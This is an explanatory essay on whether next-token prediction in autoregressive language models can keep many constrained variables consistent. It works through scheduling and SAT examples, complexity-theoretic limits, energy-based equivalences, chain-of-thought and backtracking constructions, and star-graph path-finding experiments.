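# Statistical and logical reasoning in autoregressive language models: can next-token prediction keep many variables consistent?

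## What it means for an output to be consistent, and two ways to produce one

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text. Most large ones, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are autoregressive, which means they write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and compute the probabilities for each new token from the tokens already there. Sampling means picking the next token at random according to those probabilities. The models' basic training, next-token prediction, adjusts them to assign high probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge body of existing text.

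An output is consistent when its parts satisfy all the stated constraints at once. A constraint is a rule that some combinations of values satisfy and others break. Much of what people ask language models to produce must be consistent in this sense to be correct. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2007) gives the example of a university exam timetable, where no room may hold more students than it has seats and no two exams that share a student may take place at the same time. Every line of the timetable can look sensible, but the timetable is useless if two lines clash. A filled Sudoku grid, a plan for a trip on a fixed budget or a mathematical proof can fail in the same way.

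Critics of autoregressive models say that generating text token by token includes no mechanism for enforcing consistency. Defenders reply that written reasoning, training or an external check supplies one. A problem involving three people illustrates both positions.

### Three people, three days

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cam must each take a different day from Monday to Wednesday. Ana must come before Ben, and Cam cannot take Wednesday. This is a small constraint satisfaction problem. The variables are the three people, the values each may take are the three days, and the constraints are the rules that the full assignment must satisfy together.

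There are 27 ways to give each person a day, and six of them use three different days. Only two of those six satisfy everything:

- Ana Monday, Ben Wednesday, Cam Tuesday
- Ana Tuesday, Ben Wednesday, Cam Monday

A solver is a program that finds a satisfying assignment by systematic search, or proves that none exists. It usually begins with constraint propagation, which means crossing out values that cannot appear in any solution. Ana has to come before Ben, so Ana cannot have Wednesday and Ben cannot have Monday. The solver also crosses out Wednesday for Cam. Ana and Cam can then each have Monday or Tuesday, and Ben can have Tuesday or Wednesday.

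The next deduction, that Ben cannot have Tuesday, is less obvious. Comparing people only in pairs does not rule Tuesday out, because it fits with Ana on Monday and with Cam on Monday. But Ana and Cam cannot both have Monday. To detect this conflict, the solver must treat "all three days differ" as one rule over three variables. Rossi and colleagues call that rule the all-different constraint. It has its own pruning procedure because the general one can take far more steps. For a rule over r variables with d values each, the worst-case number of steps grows as r × dʳ in general, but only as r² × d for all-different. With twenty variables and twenty values, that is roughly 10²⁷ steps against 8,000.

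So Ben has Wednesday. The constraints don't determine Ana's day, so the solver branches. It first tries Monday for Ana, which leaves Tuesday for Cam and completes a schedule. Trying Tuesday for Ana gives the other valid schedule.

No choice had to be undone here, but a cruder solver that skips propagation and tries the days in calendar order would have to undo one. It puts Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, which breaks no rule. But Cam cannot work Wednesday, so no day is left for Cam. "Ana Monday, Ben Tuesday" is a dead end, a partial output that breaks no rule yet but cannot be completed without breaking one. The solver now backtracks, meaning it undoes an earlier choice after a contradiction. It moves Ben to Wednesday, which leaves Tuesday for Cam. Better solvers also record the combination that failed so that they never try it again. If Ben could not work Wednesdays either, the search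 would run out of options and so prove that no schedule exists, which a program that only writes down three days cannot do.

### The same schedule, one token at a time

An autoregressive model writes Ana's day, then Ben's, then Cam's, and does not go back. (Treat each day as a single token.) Its foundation is the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into a product of next-token probabilities:

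p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The rule is an identity and involves no approximation. It holds for every distribution over sequences, including the one that puts probability 1/2 on each of the two valid schedules and nothing on the rest. For that distribution the next-token probabilities are these:

| Written so far | Next to write | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
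|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Ana | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ana Monday | Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana Tuesday | Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana Monday, Ben Wednesday | Cam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana Tuesday, Ben Wednesday | Cam | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A model with exactly these probabilities never writes an invalid schedule, so it never needs to backtrack.

The continuation mass of a partial output is the total probability of all its completions that satisfy the constraints. The exact probability of a next token is the continuation mass after writing that token divided by the continuation mass before. "Ana Monday" has a mass of 1/2 and "Ana Monday, Ben Tuesday" has a mass of 0, so after Ana's Monday the exact probability of Tuesday for Ben is 0. A filter that blocked only rule-breaking tokens would allow Tuesday, because it breaks no rule at that point. Every dead end has a continuation mass of 0, so exact sampling never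 enters one.

The whole difficulty is obtaining those numbers. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) writes the exact probability of the next token using a sum over every way the rest of the sequence could go. For Ana's day, that sum has nine terms for each candidate. For a page of text, it has too many terms to compute, so an autoregressive model uses a neural network to estimate the result directly from the tokens so far. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a double burden, because the network has to score both the next token itself and, implicitly, the value of all the futures it leaves open, using only the earlier tokens. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some distributions, no efficient calculation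 of this kind can exist under standard assumptions.

Even a small error in the estimate can produce inconsistent schedules. Suppose the network gives Ben's Tuesday a probability of 5% after Ana's Monday. One schedule in forty then reaches the dead end, and the model still writes a day for Cam. The softmax function, the usual final step of the network, gives every token a probability above zero, so plain sampling from a real model can make dead ends very rare but cannot exclude them.

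### Filling in or scoring the whole schedule

A model that considers all three people together, instead of going left to right, can still produce invalid schedules if it draws each person's day independently. Suppose it has the correct probabilities for each person separately, which statisticians call the marginals. Ana has Monday half the time and Tuesday half the time, Cam likewise, and Ben always has Wednesday. Independent draws give Ana and Cam four equally likely combinations, two of which put them on the same day, so half the schedules are invalid even though every individual probability is correct.

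Masked diffusion language models can produce inconsistent text when they fill in several tokens at once. In training, random tokens in a fixed-length text are masked, and the model learns to predict them from the visible ones. To generate text, the model starts with every position masked and fills the positions in any order. Filling several in one step saves time, but the model draws those tokens independently of one another. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "He is from" followed by two blanks. Filling both at once can produce "San York", a mixture of San Diego and New York. When the same model fills them one after the other, it produces a real city because the second word depends on the first. According to *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025), large masked diffusion models often fill only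 one token per pass for this reason.

That makes masked diffusion models look much like autoregressive models, and Dai and Du describe them as autoregressive samplers that use a random order and may reveal several tokens at a time. A drawback of the free order is that predictions learned separately for every possible pattern of blanks need not fit any single distribution over whole texts, whereas a fixed order always defines exactly one. But the free order also lets the model revise its draft by blanking out any part and filling it in again. In the schedule, it could blank out Ben's day and leave Ana's unchanged. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this ability to revise.

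An energy-based model gives a whole candidate output one score, the energy, which is low when the parts fit together. For the schedule, the energy could be the number of broken rules, so both valid schedules score 0 and "Ana Monday, Ben Tuesday, Cam Wednesday" scores 1. Scoring a complete schedule is easy, but finding a good one still takes a search through the candidates. Turning the scores into probabilities, called normalizing, also requires a sum over every possible output, 27 here and Vᵀ for texts of T tokens from a vocabulary of V. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026), a blog post marked as a draft, explains that both model types must normalize, but an autoregressive model does so with T sums of V terms each, while an energy-based model needs a single sum of Vᵀ terms.

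Blondel and colleagues proved that every energy-based model over sequences of bounded length has an exact autoregressive equivalent, and vice versa. Converting an autoregressive model to an energy-based one takes computation that grows linearly with sequence length. The reverse conversion takes computation that grows exponentially, because it has to account for every possible continuation. Their proof treats the scoring functions as tables of unlimited size, so it does not show that a network of practical size can represent the result.

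### The complaints and the defence

Critics of next-token prediction make three complaints:

1. The model commits to each token before anything has worked out the consequences.
2. Training rewards plausible continuations and not valid wholes.
3. Errors accumulate as the output grows longer.

Logical Intelligence, which sells an energy-based alternative, states the complaint about commitment most bluntly. Its *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) calls it "an inherent structural limitation on autoregressive language models". Jeon and colleagues make the complaint about training, pointing out that next-token prediction supervises only the local continuation and gives no explicit signal of whether a partial answer is consistent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that commitment causes errors to accumulate, since the model cannot roll back an early error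 and the error may spread through everything that follows. Miranda traces the best-known argument about length to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery.

Defenders of next-token prediction have an answer to each objection. Committing early does no harm if the model's probabilities already account for what can come later, as the exact probabilities do. A model can also work the problem out in writing before it answers, which is called chain of thought, and reasoning models are trained to do this at length. Such a model can write that giving Ben Tuesday leaves nothing for Cam, try Wednesday, and then give the schedule. The failed attempt stays in the written reasoning but is not part of the answer.

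In training, the next-token losses add up to exactly the loss for the whole sequence, so a model that reached the minimum would have the right distribution over whole sequences. Blondel and colleagues attribute failures to the difficulty of reaching that minimum, not to the objective. Errors also need not accumulate if something catches them. Miranda thinks the more useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a verifier, a program that can reject a step and have the model try again.

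Some of this disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. One question is what an autoregressive model can represent. The five rows of the table answer this for the schedule. For larger problems, the answer depends on how much computation the right probabilities require.

A proof that a network could do a task with suitable settings does not show that training will find those settings. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, studied both what models can do and what they learn, using an artificial language. They colour a branching tree from the root down, giving each node a different colour from its parent, and print only the bottom row. A printed row is valid if some colouring of the hidden part fits it. When each node has enough children for the number of colours, a model that sees only a limited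 stretch of its recent output almost always writes an invalid row. The researchers compare this to a program that fails to compile even though each of its functions compiles. A model with a written working memory can sample valid rows exactly, and the memory needs to grow only with the logarithm of the row's length. Neural networks trained on the language by ordinary next-token prediction behaved as the theory predicted, both with and without the written memory. This is good evidence that written reasoning can change what a model learns to do, but the researchers designed the language's hidden structure and could spell it out in the training text.

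A whole system can produce consistent outputs even when the model inside it often fails to. If half of a model's schedules are invalid, a checker, which is a program outside the model, can test each one against the constraints and have the model sample again after every rejection. The system then delivers only valid schedules, after two attempts on average. Alternatively, the model can translate the three rules into a solver's input language, and the solver can find a valid schedule. Neither arrangement makes the model better at scheduling, but someone who wants a working timetable may not care.

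## A logic formula written as a language model: what left-to-right generation can compute

Listing all 27 combinations of people and days gave the exact next-token probabilities for the schedule. A page of text has too many possible versions to list, so an exact method would need a shortcut. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives strong reasons to think that no shortcut exists for some outputs. The proofs use logic formulas.

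Take three variables, A, B and C, each either true or false, and three rules:

- If A is true, B is true.
- If A is true, B is false.
- At least one of B and C is true.

A truth assignment gives every variable a value. If 1 means true and 0 means false, an assignment to A, B and C is three bits, so there are eight possible assignments. A cannot be true, because B would then have to be both true and false. Of the four assignments where A is false, the last rule excludes 000, so only 001, 010 and 011 satisfy the formula.

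The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a formula has any satisfying assignment. A person can check every case when there are three variables, but 100 variables give about 10³⁰ cases. No known method is fast on every formula.

### A model that stops early when the formula is true

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) turns any such formula into a small autoregressive model. The model writes m random bits, one per variable, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It then evaluates the formula on those bits. If they satisfy the formula, the model writes an end marker. Otherwise, it writes one of two equally likely filler tokens and then the end marker.

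Every next-token probability in this model is easy to compute, since the only real work is evaluating the formula once. Complete sequences have just two possible probabilities:

- 2⁻ᵐ if the bits satisfy the formula
- 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ if they don't, because the choice of filler halves the probability

For the formula above, m is 3. Three sequences have probability 1/8 each, and the five failing assignments give ten sequences with probability 1/16 each.

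In the model's most probable sequence, the token after the m bits shows whether the formula is satisfiable. If the formula has a solution, this sequence contains one, because sequences with solutions are twice as probable as the others. If it has none, all sequences are equally probable and each contains a filler. Picking the most probable token at each step does not help find the sequence, because both values of every bit have probability 1/2.

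A method for finding the most likely sequence would therefore solve SAT. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of problems where a fast method can check a proposed solution. SAT is in NP because evaluating the formula checks a proposed truth assignment. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, and so is finding the most likely sequence. Most researchers believe no fast method exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it.

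Computing the probability of a particular length can be harder still. Only satisfying assignments produce sequences of exactly m + 1 tokens, so the probability of that length is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, or 3/8 in the example. Multiplying this probability by 2ᵐ gives the number of solutions. Counting solutions is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard"), which means that a fast method for it could be used to quickly count the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. Each rule in the example involves only two variables, and for formulas made entirely of such rules, fast methods can find a solution or show that there is none, but counting the solutions is still #P-hard.

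Exact sampling at a fixed length depends on such counts through the continuation mass. In the example model, this mass is 3/8 before any output. It is still 3/8 after A = 0, but it is 0 after A = 1. An exact sampler must therefore always write A = 0. The unconstrained model writes A = 1 half the time, and that choice breaks no rule until B has a value. After A = 0, two of the three solutions have B = 1, so the exact probability of B = 1 is 2/3.

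Methods that use less computation distort these proportions. Suppose that a filter blocks rule-breaking bits and also happens to avoid A = 1. It would still choose B = 0 half the time, so it would produce 001 with probability 1/2 and the other two solutions with probability 1/4 each, when all three should be equally likely. Pachet and Roy call this distortion a hidden bias and say that most practical systems for constrained generation have it. Sampling repeatedly and keeping only outputs of the right length avoids this bias. It takes fewer than three attempts on average in the example, but would take about 10³⁰ for a formula with 100 variables and one solution.

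The same argument covers lines with an exact number of syllables and gaps that must fit the text after them. A fixed opening is easy to handle, because the model can continue from it. Models with a small memory are also easy to constrain. If each token depends only on the one before it, a table with one entry per token and remaining length holds every continuation mass, and a program can fill it in backwards from the end. A language model's next token may depend on everything before it, so no such table exists in general.

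Writing a line of twelve syllables is much easier than solving SAT, so these results probably don't explain why language models often miss a requested meter by one syllable, though Pachet and Roy suggest they do. The hard cases in the proof are models built around hard formulas, whereas twelve-syllable lines are plentiful and easy to find by trial and error.

### One distribution for every formula

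Pachet and Roy's proof uses a separate model for each formula, so it doesn't establish a limit for any single model. Lin and colleagues put all the formulas into one distribution over strings, where each string is a formula followed by an assignment. A string's score is positive if the assignment satisfies the formula, as 010 does for the three rules above, and zero if it doesn't. All solutions of a formula have the same score.

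Scoring a complete string is fast because it only requires checking the assignment against the formula. But generating the first bit after the formula is hard. The exact probability that this bit is 1 is the share of solutions that start with 1, and a generator has to determine whether that share is zero before it has written any of the assignment.

An unsatisfiable formula never appears in the distribution, so the probability of a bit after it is undefined. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem with a helper formula that adds a new variable X in front. The helper formula is true when either all the variables, including X, are false, or X is true and the original formula holds. The example then has four solutions, 0000, 1001, 1010 and 1011, and X is true in three of them. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, only the all-false solution remains. The probability that X is true is therefore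 above zero exactly when the original formula is satisfiable, so a fast way to compute that probability would solve SAT quickly.

Rough estimates don't avoid the problem. Suppose the helper formula also has ten spare variables, which may take any values when X is true but must be false otherwise. Each solution of the original formula now gives 1,024 solutions of the helper formula. The probability that X is false is 1 if the original formula is unsatisfiable, and at most 1/1,025 if it is satisfiable. Even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 30 would show whether the original formula is satisfiable. Lin and colleagues extend the result to distributions in which every string has some probability, so using the softmax function, which never outputs an exact zero, doesn't avoid the problem either.

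More training doesn't remove the limit. The proof holds however the model's weights are chosen, even with unlimited data and computation. The number of weights can grow with the length of the text, but no faster than some fixed power of that length. (With exponentially many weights, a model could store every answer in a lookup table.) The proof assumes that some problems in NP can't be solved by programs whose size is limited in the same way, even with a different program for each input length. This assumption, written NP ⊄ P/poly, is stronger than P ≠ NP, but most complexity theorists accept it too.

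An energy-based model can represent this distribution because it only has to score complete strings. But finding a high-scoring assignment for a given formula still requires solving SAT. If the assignments are deleted, leaving only the satisfiable formulas, then giving a positive score to exactly those strings also requires solving SAT. Lin and colleagues show that no compact energy-based model can do this under the same assumption.

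Miranda's formulas give a million terms for normalizing an autoregressive model over texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and about 10⁹⁴ terms for an energy-based model. The autoregressive model's small sums make its next-token probabilities add up to one, but they don't ensure that those probabilities reflect which continuations are valid. An energy-based model doesn't need to be normalized when it only has to compare two candidates, because both would be divided by the same sum.

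In pilot experiments, Lin and colleagues trained purely energy-based text models, which predicted unseen text worse than autoregressive ones. A hybrid model multiplied the autoregressive model's probability for a text by a learned score for the whole text. It did slightly better than the autoregressive model alone on all three datasets.

### How a next-token score can include the future

Blondel and colleagues proved an equivalence between energy-based and autoregressive models, and the derivation shows precisely what a next-token predictor would have to compute.

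Let s be the text so far, y a possible next token, and r(s, y) the score for adding y to s. The score of a complete text is the sum of the scores at each step. If only finished texts are scored, the last step can be given the whole score and every earlier step zero. The energy-based model makes each text's probability proportional to e raised to its total score, so a higher score means a lower energy.

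To find the probability of y, add up the contributions of every completion that begins with it. Define V(s), the value of the text so far, as the logarithm of the sum of e^(remaining score) over all completions of s. (This V is not the vocabulary size.) The completions that begin with y contribute e^r(s, y) for the token itself, multiplied by e^V(s + y) for everything that can follow. The probability of y is therefore proportional to

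e^(r(s, y) + V(s + y))

An autoregressive network gives each possible token a score q, and the softmax makes the token's probability proportional to e^q. The two models agree if

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

Nothing follows the end marker, so q = r there. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q(s, y)) over all next tokens y, so a program can compute q and V by starting from finished texts and working backwards.

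In the example, suppose that satisfying assignments score 0 and all others score −20. The values are then as follows.

| Bits so far | Completions that satisfy the formula | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 4 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0 of 4 | −18.61 |
| 00 | 1 of 2 | 0.00 |
| 01 | 2 of 2 | 0.69 |

Failing assignments add almost nothing to the sums, so when solutions remain, e^V is very nearly their number. The probability of starting with 1 is about three in a billion. After a 0, the values 0.00 and 0.69 make B = 1 twice as likely as B = 0, matching the exact calculation above. V summarizes every continuation in one number, and a network with the right q would plan ahead perfectly while writing one token at a time.

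Blondel and colleagues also bound the effect of small errors in q. Let ε be the largest error in q over all partial texts and next tokens, and let T be the maximum length. The KL divergence between the energy-based and autoregressive models, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is then at most 2Tε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2. If the energy-based model's texts are almost always valid, this guarantees only that at least e⁻², or about 14%, of the autoregressive model's texts are valid. Guaranteeing 99% would require errors no larger than about 0.00005. Real models may do much better, because the bound allows for the worst error at every position, including in texts the model would almost never write.

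The theorem doesn't conflict with Lin and colleagues' result, because a table of unlimited size can hold V for every possible text. Blondel and colleagues also cite a proof that a suitable transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can approximate q as closely as desired. But that proof is for a fixed vocabulary and maximum length, so it gives no useful limit on how large the network must become as texts get longer.

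Blondel and colleagues ran their experiments on vocabularies and texts small enough that they could compute the full normalizing sum. An autoregressive transformer and an energy-based one reached the same minimum loss, with similar loss curves throughout training. This confirms the equivalence where V is easy to compute, but the experiments didn't test formulas for which V is hard to compute.

The equation also describes a common way of refining language models, in which developers use reinforcement learning to reward good outputs and penalize moving too far from the original model. Ideally, this training produces an energy-based model, in which the original probabilities are reweighted by the reward and normalized over all texts. If the reward comes from a consistency checker, the developers are in effect training the network to learn V.

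### Computing before committing

Lin and colleagues' example is hard because the model must choose the first bit before it has done enough computation. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much serial computation it can do before choosing the next token. Writing out its reasoning first lets it do more computation before it answers.

Lin and colleagues show that hidden text can lift the limit for some distributions if it comes before the visible output, but adds no power if it comes after. For instance, a model could first write a hidden assignment and then a formula which that assignment satisfies. Deleting the assignment leaves a satisfiable formula, and a model that always worked this way would produce a distribution that no compact autoregressive or energy-based model can match directly. This helps with composing puzzles, where the author can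 start from the solution, but not with finding an assignment for a given formula.

How much written reasoning can help with a problem depends on how long the reasoning is. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what transformers can compute with different numbers of written steps, building partly on earlier results. In the table, n is the length of the input. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and changes state with each symbol it reads.

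| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot follow every finite-state machine, or always tell whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another |
| About log n | Little more, and still cannot always solve the one-way network problem |
| About n | Can follow any finite-state machine |
| About n² | Can solve the one-way network problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Can solve exactly the problems in P |

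(The statements about what transformers cannot do rely on standard complexity assumptions.)

To prove that written steps add power, Merrill and Sabharwal make the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine. When the machine reads a tape cell, the transformer looks back through its tokens for the last write to that cell. The text therefore serves as memory, even though the model can only add to it. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes the same gain in terms of depth: written steps let a fixed number of layers do serial work that would otherwise need a growing number.

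The imitation uses an idealized transformer. Its attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens, averages exactly over the best matches, and one of its normalization steps is slightly more general than usual. The upper limits hold without these idealizations and imply that reasoning whose length grows as a fixed power of the formula's length can solve every SAT instance only if P = NP. Written reasoning greatly extends what a transformer can compute, but on the hardest formulas the text may have to be exponentially long.

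### Writing out a backtracking search

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) constructed a transformer that solves 3-SAT problems by writing out a backtracking search. They proved that, for any chosen maximum number of variables p, a transformer with seven layers can decide whether any 3-SAT formula with up to p variables can be satisfied. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three conditions, at least one of which must hold.

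On the formula with A, B and C, such a search might guess that A is true, deduce that B is true, find that this contradicts another rule, write a backtrack token and continue with A false. The failed guess remains in the text because text can only be appended, but the tokens after the backtrack token start from a corrected assignment.

The construction represents each clause and the current assignment as lists of zeros and ones. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the number of the clause's conditions that can still hold. A count of zero means a contradiction, and a count of one means the remaining condition must hold, unless it already does. Attention performs this calculation for all clauses at once, and the result determines whether the next token is a deduction, a guess, a backtrack or a final answer.

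The proof allows up to p × 2ᵖ⁺¹ written steps for a formula with p variables, which is about 42 million for 20 variables. Pan and colleagues built the transformer by setting its weights by hand instead of training it, and ran it on 102,000 formulas with 4 to 20 variables. It answered all of them correctly. It never used more than 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables, because deduction ruled out most of the search. This limit still grows exponentially, and if the same pattern continued, it would reach about 200,000 tokens at 100 variables and 100 million at 200.

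They also trained ordinary transformers with 70 million and 160 million parameters on written searches for 500,000 formulas. On new formulas of the sizes seen in training, the models correctly decided satisfiability more than 99% of the time, even when the formulas came from a different random distribution. The test was demanding because some formulas came in pairs that differed by a single token, one satisfiable and the other not. Every step of the written search was correct in 86% to 99% of cases, depending on the data. But accuracy dropped sharply on formulas with more variables than the models had trained on, so they had not learned a procedure that works for any size.

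*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why learning from search records is difficult. First, the facts that the model needs may be scattered through a long text. If it recalls each fact with probability r and needs k of them, its chance of getting them all right falls as rᵏ. Second, the model may learn to rely on the wrong information. Whether to backtrack depends only on the current state of the search, but transformers trained on full records made different decisions in the same state when they had reached it by different routes.

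Restating the current state at each step solves the problem of scattered facts. Phua and colleagues blocked the model's attention to earlier decisions, so that identical states always produced identical decisions, however the model had reached them. In their experiments, the transformer chose the guesses and decided when to backtrack, while ordinary software performed the deductions and exposed any contradiction. It remained an open problem to recognize, before a contradiction appears, that the continuation mass is zero and the state is a dead end.

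Another way to keep old attempts from interfering is to give each part of the search its own text. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model to call itself on smaller versions of a formula. Each call sees the original problem and the current partial assignment, and returns only its result. The model correctly decided satisfiability for 98% of easy formulas, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, although it was trained only on easy and medium formulas. The best scores among much larger general-purpose models, given only a prompt, were 88%, 65% and 53%.

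The 64% score on hard formulas is modest, since guessing would score 50% and the comparison favours the fine-tuned model. In theory, recursion lets a model with a context of polynomial length solve problems beyond P. Recursion reduces how much text must be in context at once, but the total text generated can still be exponential.

### What the limits imply for a timetable

These theorems concern the worst cases as problems grow without limit, so they don't rule out a language model producing an ordinary timetable. For a formula with 20 variables, a table with about a million rows holds every answer, and any model large enough to contain the table could in principle respond immediately.

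If P ≠ NP, every solver that always gives the right answer must also be slow on some formulas, however it searches. But a solver can keep working for as long as a formula requires. It may finish one in a few steps and spend hours on another before it reports a value for A. A transformer that answers immediately does roughly the same amount of computation for two formulas of equal length, even if one is much harder. A solver with an equally small step limit would fail on hard formulas too.

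This narrows Logical Intelligence's claim that autoregressive models have an inherent structural limitation. The claim holds for hard problems when the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning relaxes the limit, but only as far as its length allows. Replacing the model with one that scores whole outputs doesn't remove the need to search for an output that scores well.

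We know little from theory about how hard typical problems are. Lin and colleagues don't know whether their limit applies to most sets of strings that are easy to check or only to specially constructed ones, and they connect this to unsolved questions about the average difficulty of NP problems. Pan and colleagues' searches were short even though their formulas were near the ratio of clauses to variables at which random formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. But those formulas were random, unlike real timetables, and had at most 20 variables.

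NP-hardness cannot explain why a language model double-books a room in a timetable that a solver can complete in a second. Either the model did too little computation before it gave an answer, or it learned the wrong next-token probabilities in training.

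## Path-finding and rule-following: what training on next tokens teaches

Two experiments distinguish what a network can represent from what training teaches it. Both use problems that can always be solved by a short procedure, which a network of modest size can carry out. NP-hardness and a lack of layers therefore can't explain wrong answers, so the cause must be the training.

### One hard step and many easy ones

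In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave models a star-shaped graph, in which several arms extend from a centre and never meet. The prompt lists the links in random order, followed by the centre and the end of one arm. The model must write the path between them.

Suppose the links are 3→9, 7→5, 1→8, 9→4, 7→3 and 5→1, the centre is 7 and the requested end is 8. The easy method is to work backwards from the end. The only link into 8 comes from 1, the only link into 1 comes from 5, and the only link into 5 comes from the centre, so the answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. A model that writes 3 after 7 can't reach 8 by following the links. The exact probability of being the next node after 7 is therefore 1 for node 5 and 0 for node 3.

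Language models normally learn by teacher forcing. At every position, the training program shows the model the correct text so far, whatever the model itself would have written, and scores its prediction of the next token. This keeps training stable and lets the hardware process all positions at once. For the path above, it creates three separate exercises:

| Correct path so far | Node to predict | Simplest way to find it |
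|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace back from 8 to the centre |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Look up the link that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Look up the link that starts at 1 |

Only the first exercise requires looking ahead. In the others, the model can copy the answer from a single link because the program has revealed the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once a model has learned the lookup, the later nodes have nothing more to teach it. Only the first node still rewards backward tracing, and it rewards the complete procedure or nothing. If each of four steps could use any of ten operations, only one of 10,000 combinations would give the right node. (The search is much shorter if the network tends to repeat one operation, which would work here, as the paper acknowledges.)

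The researchers trained a small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each model saw 200,000 graphs of one fixed shape and took its test on new graphs of that shape. These are the percentages of correct paths for GPT-2 Large:

| Arms | Nodes in the path | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Path hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
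| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, accuracy was about one divided by the number of arms, the same as guessing the first step at random. The other two models did no better. Given a random first node, all three almost always followed that arm to its end, except on the 20-arm graphs, where training itself went badly. Given the correct first node, the small transformer completed even 40-node paths with few errors. Its failures therefore came mainly from guessing the first step, rather than from errors accumulating along the path.

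Both repairs remove the blind guess. Writing the path backwards turns every step into a lookup. Hiding the path replaces the revealed nodes with identical dummy tokens, so the model has to predict every node from the graph alone. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes near the requested end first and worked back towards the centre. But this task is much harder, and on the longest paths and the 20-arm graphs GPT-2 Large could not even fit its training data. The two models trained from scratch failed on almost all the graphs.

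Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no wrapper added after training can fix such a model, which is too strong for this task. A checker could compare the last node with the requested end and have the model try again until they match, which would take as many attempts on average as there are arms. Their conclusion is more convincing when an output contains many blind guesses, since ten guesses among five options each would take about ten million attempts.

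The experiment covers one artificial task and no large models. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained on novels would invent arbitrary plot twists for the same reason. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the failure.

### Small changes that make the star task learnable

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the star task a "minimal textbook adversarial example to next-token learning". Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that it is too fragile to support a general claim against next-token prediction. Frydenlund trained eight-layer transformers on a stream of fresh graphs. With ordinary training they failed even on graphs of nine nodes, but several small changes let them succeed while keeping teacher forcing:

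- hiding or replacing some of the revealed nodes
- asking for a path to any node on the arm, not always the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees and testing on stars

Some of these changes leave the cheat available, so the cheat alone cannot explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that each change adds easier versions of the hard step. If the requested node is sometimes two links from the centre, the model can learn to trace back one link, then two, and so on. The original task has only full-length arms, so it lacks these easier cases.

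Another of Frydenlund's results suggests that choosing an arm is not the main difficulty. Some models had to start by writing out matching pairs of first and end nodes, which requires following arms but not choosing between them. They could list the right nodes but failed to match them, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task.

This weakens the case against next-token prediction, because real text contains problems of many lengths and rarely repeats one shape 200,000 times. But it does not show that ordinary training works for harder searches. All of Frydenlund's methods did worse as the graphs grew, and the graphs had at most five arms and 15 nodes per path.

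Other researchers changed what the model predicts. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next two tokens instead of one, on stars with two arms and three-node paths. Its attention patterns showed that it worked backwards from the requested end, and an eight-layer model did the same on stars with five arms and five-node paths. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its next internal state as well as the next token. It solved every star graph tested, while three other methods that predict additional tokens did not. On stories, those methods also became worse at predicting the next token.

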